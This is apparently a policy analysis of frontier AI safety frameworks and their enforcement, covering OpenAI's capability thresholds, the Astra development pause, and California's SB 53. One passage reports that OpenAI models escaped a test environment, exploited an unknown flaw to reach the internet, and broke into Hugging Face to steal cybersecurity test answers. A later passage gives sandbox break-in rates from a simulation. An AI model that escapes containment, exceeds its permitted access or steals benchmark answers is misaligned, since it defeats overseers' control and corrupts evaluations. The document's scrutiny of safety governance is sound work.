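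The timing also counts against OpenAI, because it explained the narrower reading in the report released with the product, when it already knew which reading would suit the launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release. In contract law, courts sometimes read an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it. A developer could apply the same rule to its framework by following the stricter reading until it publishes a clarification, and by publishing clarifications only between launches.

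In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a closed test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

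This shows that an exemption based on a model lacking an ability can go out of date within months. The models in the breach were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so this does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. OpenAI would have been better prepared if it had built the safeguards when the first High model arrived.

### Treating a threshold as crossed

OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold than in deciding what to do next. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology and switched on the safeguards, even though it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had also switched on safeguards as a precaution for Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

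OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, writing in the system card that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached High. The critics were therefore objecting to a launch in which OpenAI had already classified the model cautiously. They could still be right, since a company can put a model in the stricter category and then read that category's requirements narrowly.

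Precaution is easy when a company already has the safeguards, but much harder at the Critical level, where the framework calls for halting development. The Hugging Face breach raised the question of whether OpenAI had already reached that level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-protected target.

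Several experts thought the models in the breach met this definition. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but noted that the phrase about severity left room for dispute, since the flaws in the breach may not have been of the most serious kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question directly, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish what it learned. In later posts, it implied an answer by rating GPT-5.6 Sol as High and calling a different model the first at Critical.

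### Astra and the order to halt

That model was Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

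OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. As of 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other tasks involving Astra remained paused. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

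On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. Four days later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was indeed Critical. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough to release the model, with only a small group of testers getting access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first.

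The safeguards were clearly stronger than before. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. But the framework sets no required refusal rate, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 91.5% is enough. A single pass mark is hard to choose because refusals are only one of several layers of protection. Still, before running the tests, OpenAI could have published the combined failure rate it was prepared to accept.

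Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how strictly one reads it. OpenAI slowed Astra's development but never stopped it completely, and some training continued under tighter controls. The promise was to halt only until OpenAI had specified safeguards for a Critical model, and it specified many of them in August. A complete stop might also have interrupted the testing and safety work needed to specify the rest. This seems a fair argument that OpenAI kept the substance of its promise, but it can't be checked against the framework, which contains no Critical standard. The 2025 version described safeguards only for High, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

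OpenAI did not publish that update in time. On 18 August it said only that it would "evolve" the framework, and it does not seem to have published a new version by early December. OpenAI therefore decided what Critical safeguards should be while it had a Critical model waiting for release, which is what setting a threshold in advance is supposed to prevent.

Even so, Astra is among the better examples of a company acting on a threshold when doing so was expensive. OpenAI announced the problem within a day, before it was certain, and accepted real delays. The threshold was only part of the cause, since the two-week training pause followed the breach. A public failure had made caution easier to justify to customers and investors, and a company with a clean record might have found it harder to slow down because of a test result alone.

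### What SB 53 requires

California's law applies to AI models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modifications. A developer that trains a model with $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations and then adds $3 \times 10^{25}$ of reinforcement learning reaches $1.1 \times 10^{26}$, so it can't avoid the law by splitting its training into stages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must have a framework.

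The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It sets few safety requirements of its own and mostly holds developers to those they set themselves.

| What the law requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Which abilities count as dangerous, and what safeguards they need |
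| Publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model | How large a modification has to be to count as substantial |
| Publish any material modification to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Which modifications are material, and when to make them |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about its risks or compliance | How to interpret its own framework, as long as its statements are reasonable and in good faith |

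The second row matters most for material change thresholds. The law requires the framework to describe how the developer decides when a model has been modified substantially enough to need a new report, but it does not define a substantial modification. This is a reasonable approach to a fast-moving technology, and it forces each developer to set a criterion in advance, although that criterion can be another vague phrase.

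OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as its framework under California's law. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update a safety report if further training has "materially" changed the model's abilities, if new uses have materially increased the risk, or after a serious incident. OpenAI will also consider an update every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. These provisions don't include a numerical threshold for "materially" or a separate test for a substantial modification under California's law.

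Thresholds also vary between developers. Anthropic's research threshold is met when AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is met when producing a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. A company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far from OpenAI's. The law allows both, and the public can at least compare them because both are published.

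### Two frameworks at one company

OpenAI now has two safety documents, the Preparedness Framework and a 2026 document that it names as its legal framework. The more demanding promises are mostly in the Preparedness Framework. The 2026 document keeps the earlier capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons almost word for word, but it leaves out the order to halt development at the highest level and the requirement at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. It contains a more general promise not to release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

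OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. A separate legal document is sensible because the two define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework sets the level at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above California's definition. The law also applies to models above a fixed amount of compute, while the Preparedness Framework does not depend on a compute threshold.

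The arrangement nevertheless makes some promises harder to enforce. If a future model reached Critical and OpenAI did not halt, California would have to argue that the Preparedness Framework was also part of the company's legal framework, or that its public statements had been misleading. The law may even encourage developers to keep the two documents separate, because a developer that puts more promises in its legal framework than the law requires has more ways to break the law. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring a developer's legal framework to include every published safety threshold the developer uses.

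OpenAI reuses its old thresholds, which it designed to catch harm to thousands of people, but the law covers incidents that kill more than 50. A model could conceivably help cause the smaller disaster without reaching a threshold meant for the larger one. OpenAI should explain why the same thresholds suit both.

### The 30-day justification

SB 53 also lets developers change their frameworks at short notice, because the 30-day deadline for publishing a change starts when the change is made. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and launched Claude Opus 4 eight days later. It published the change before the launch, but if the law had been in force, it could have waited until 13 June, three weeks after the launch, to publish the new text and its reasons. A waiting period before looser limits take effect, like the one for executives' trading plans, would make the rule much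 stronger.

The fines are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek a fine. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $1 million every eight minutes. Several violations could cost more, and a formal finding that a company had broken its safety promises would probably hurt it more than the fine. But the fines themselves would not deter a company facing an expensive delay.

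No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December 2026. After the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Johnston called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company chooses its own plan and can change it, but must be honest about it. A ruling on the disputed clause would be useful even if OpenAI won, because developers would learn how closely the state reads their safety frameworks.

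### New York, federal pre-emption and outside auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days in most cases. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Federal action could still displace both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal for a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress does not seem to have passed an overriding statute by early December 2026. A single national rule would spare companies from following several slightly different state laws. But if Congress removed the state duties without creating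 equivalent federal ones, the frameworks would go back to being voluntary in the United States.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

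OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include procedures for resolving disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publication.

Auditors under the accord could take on the narrower job of deciding, before a release, whether an updated model still falls under an earlier assessment. None of the published frameworks gives this job to an outsider. For GPT-4.1, auditors would have needed only the test results and the earlier report to decide whether the model required its own report. The January standards could assign auditors that decision and require companies to give notice before replacing an auditor who had decided against them.
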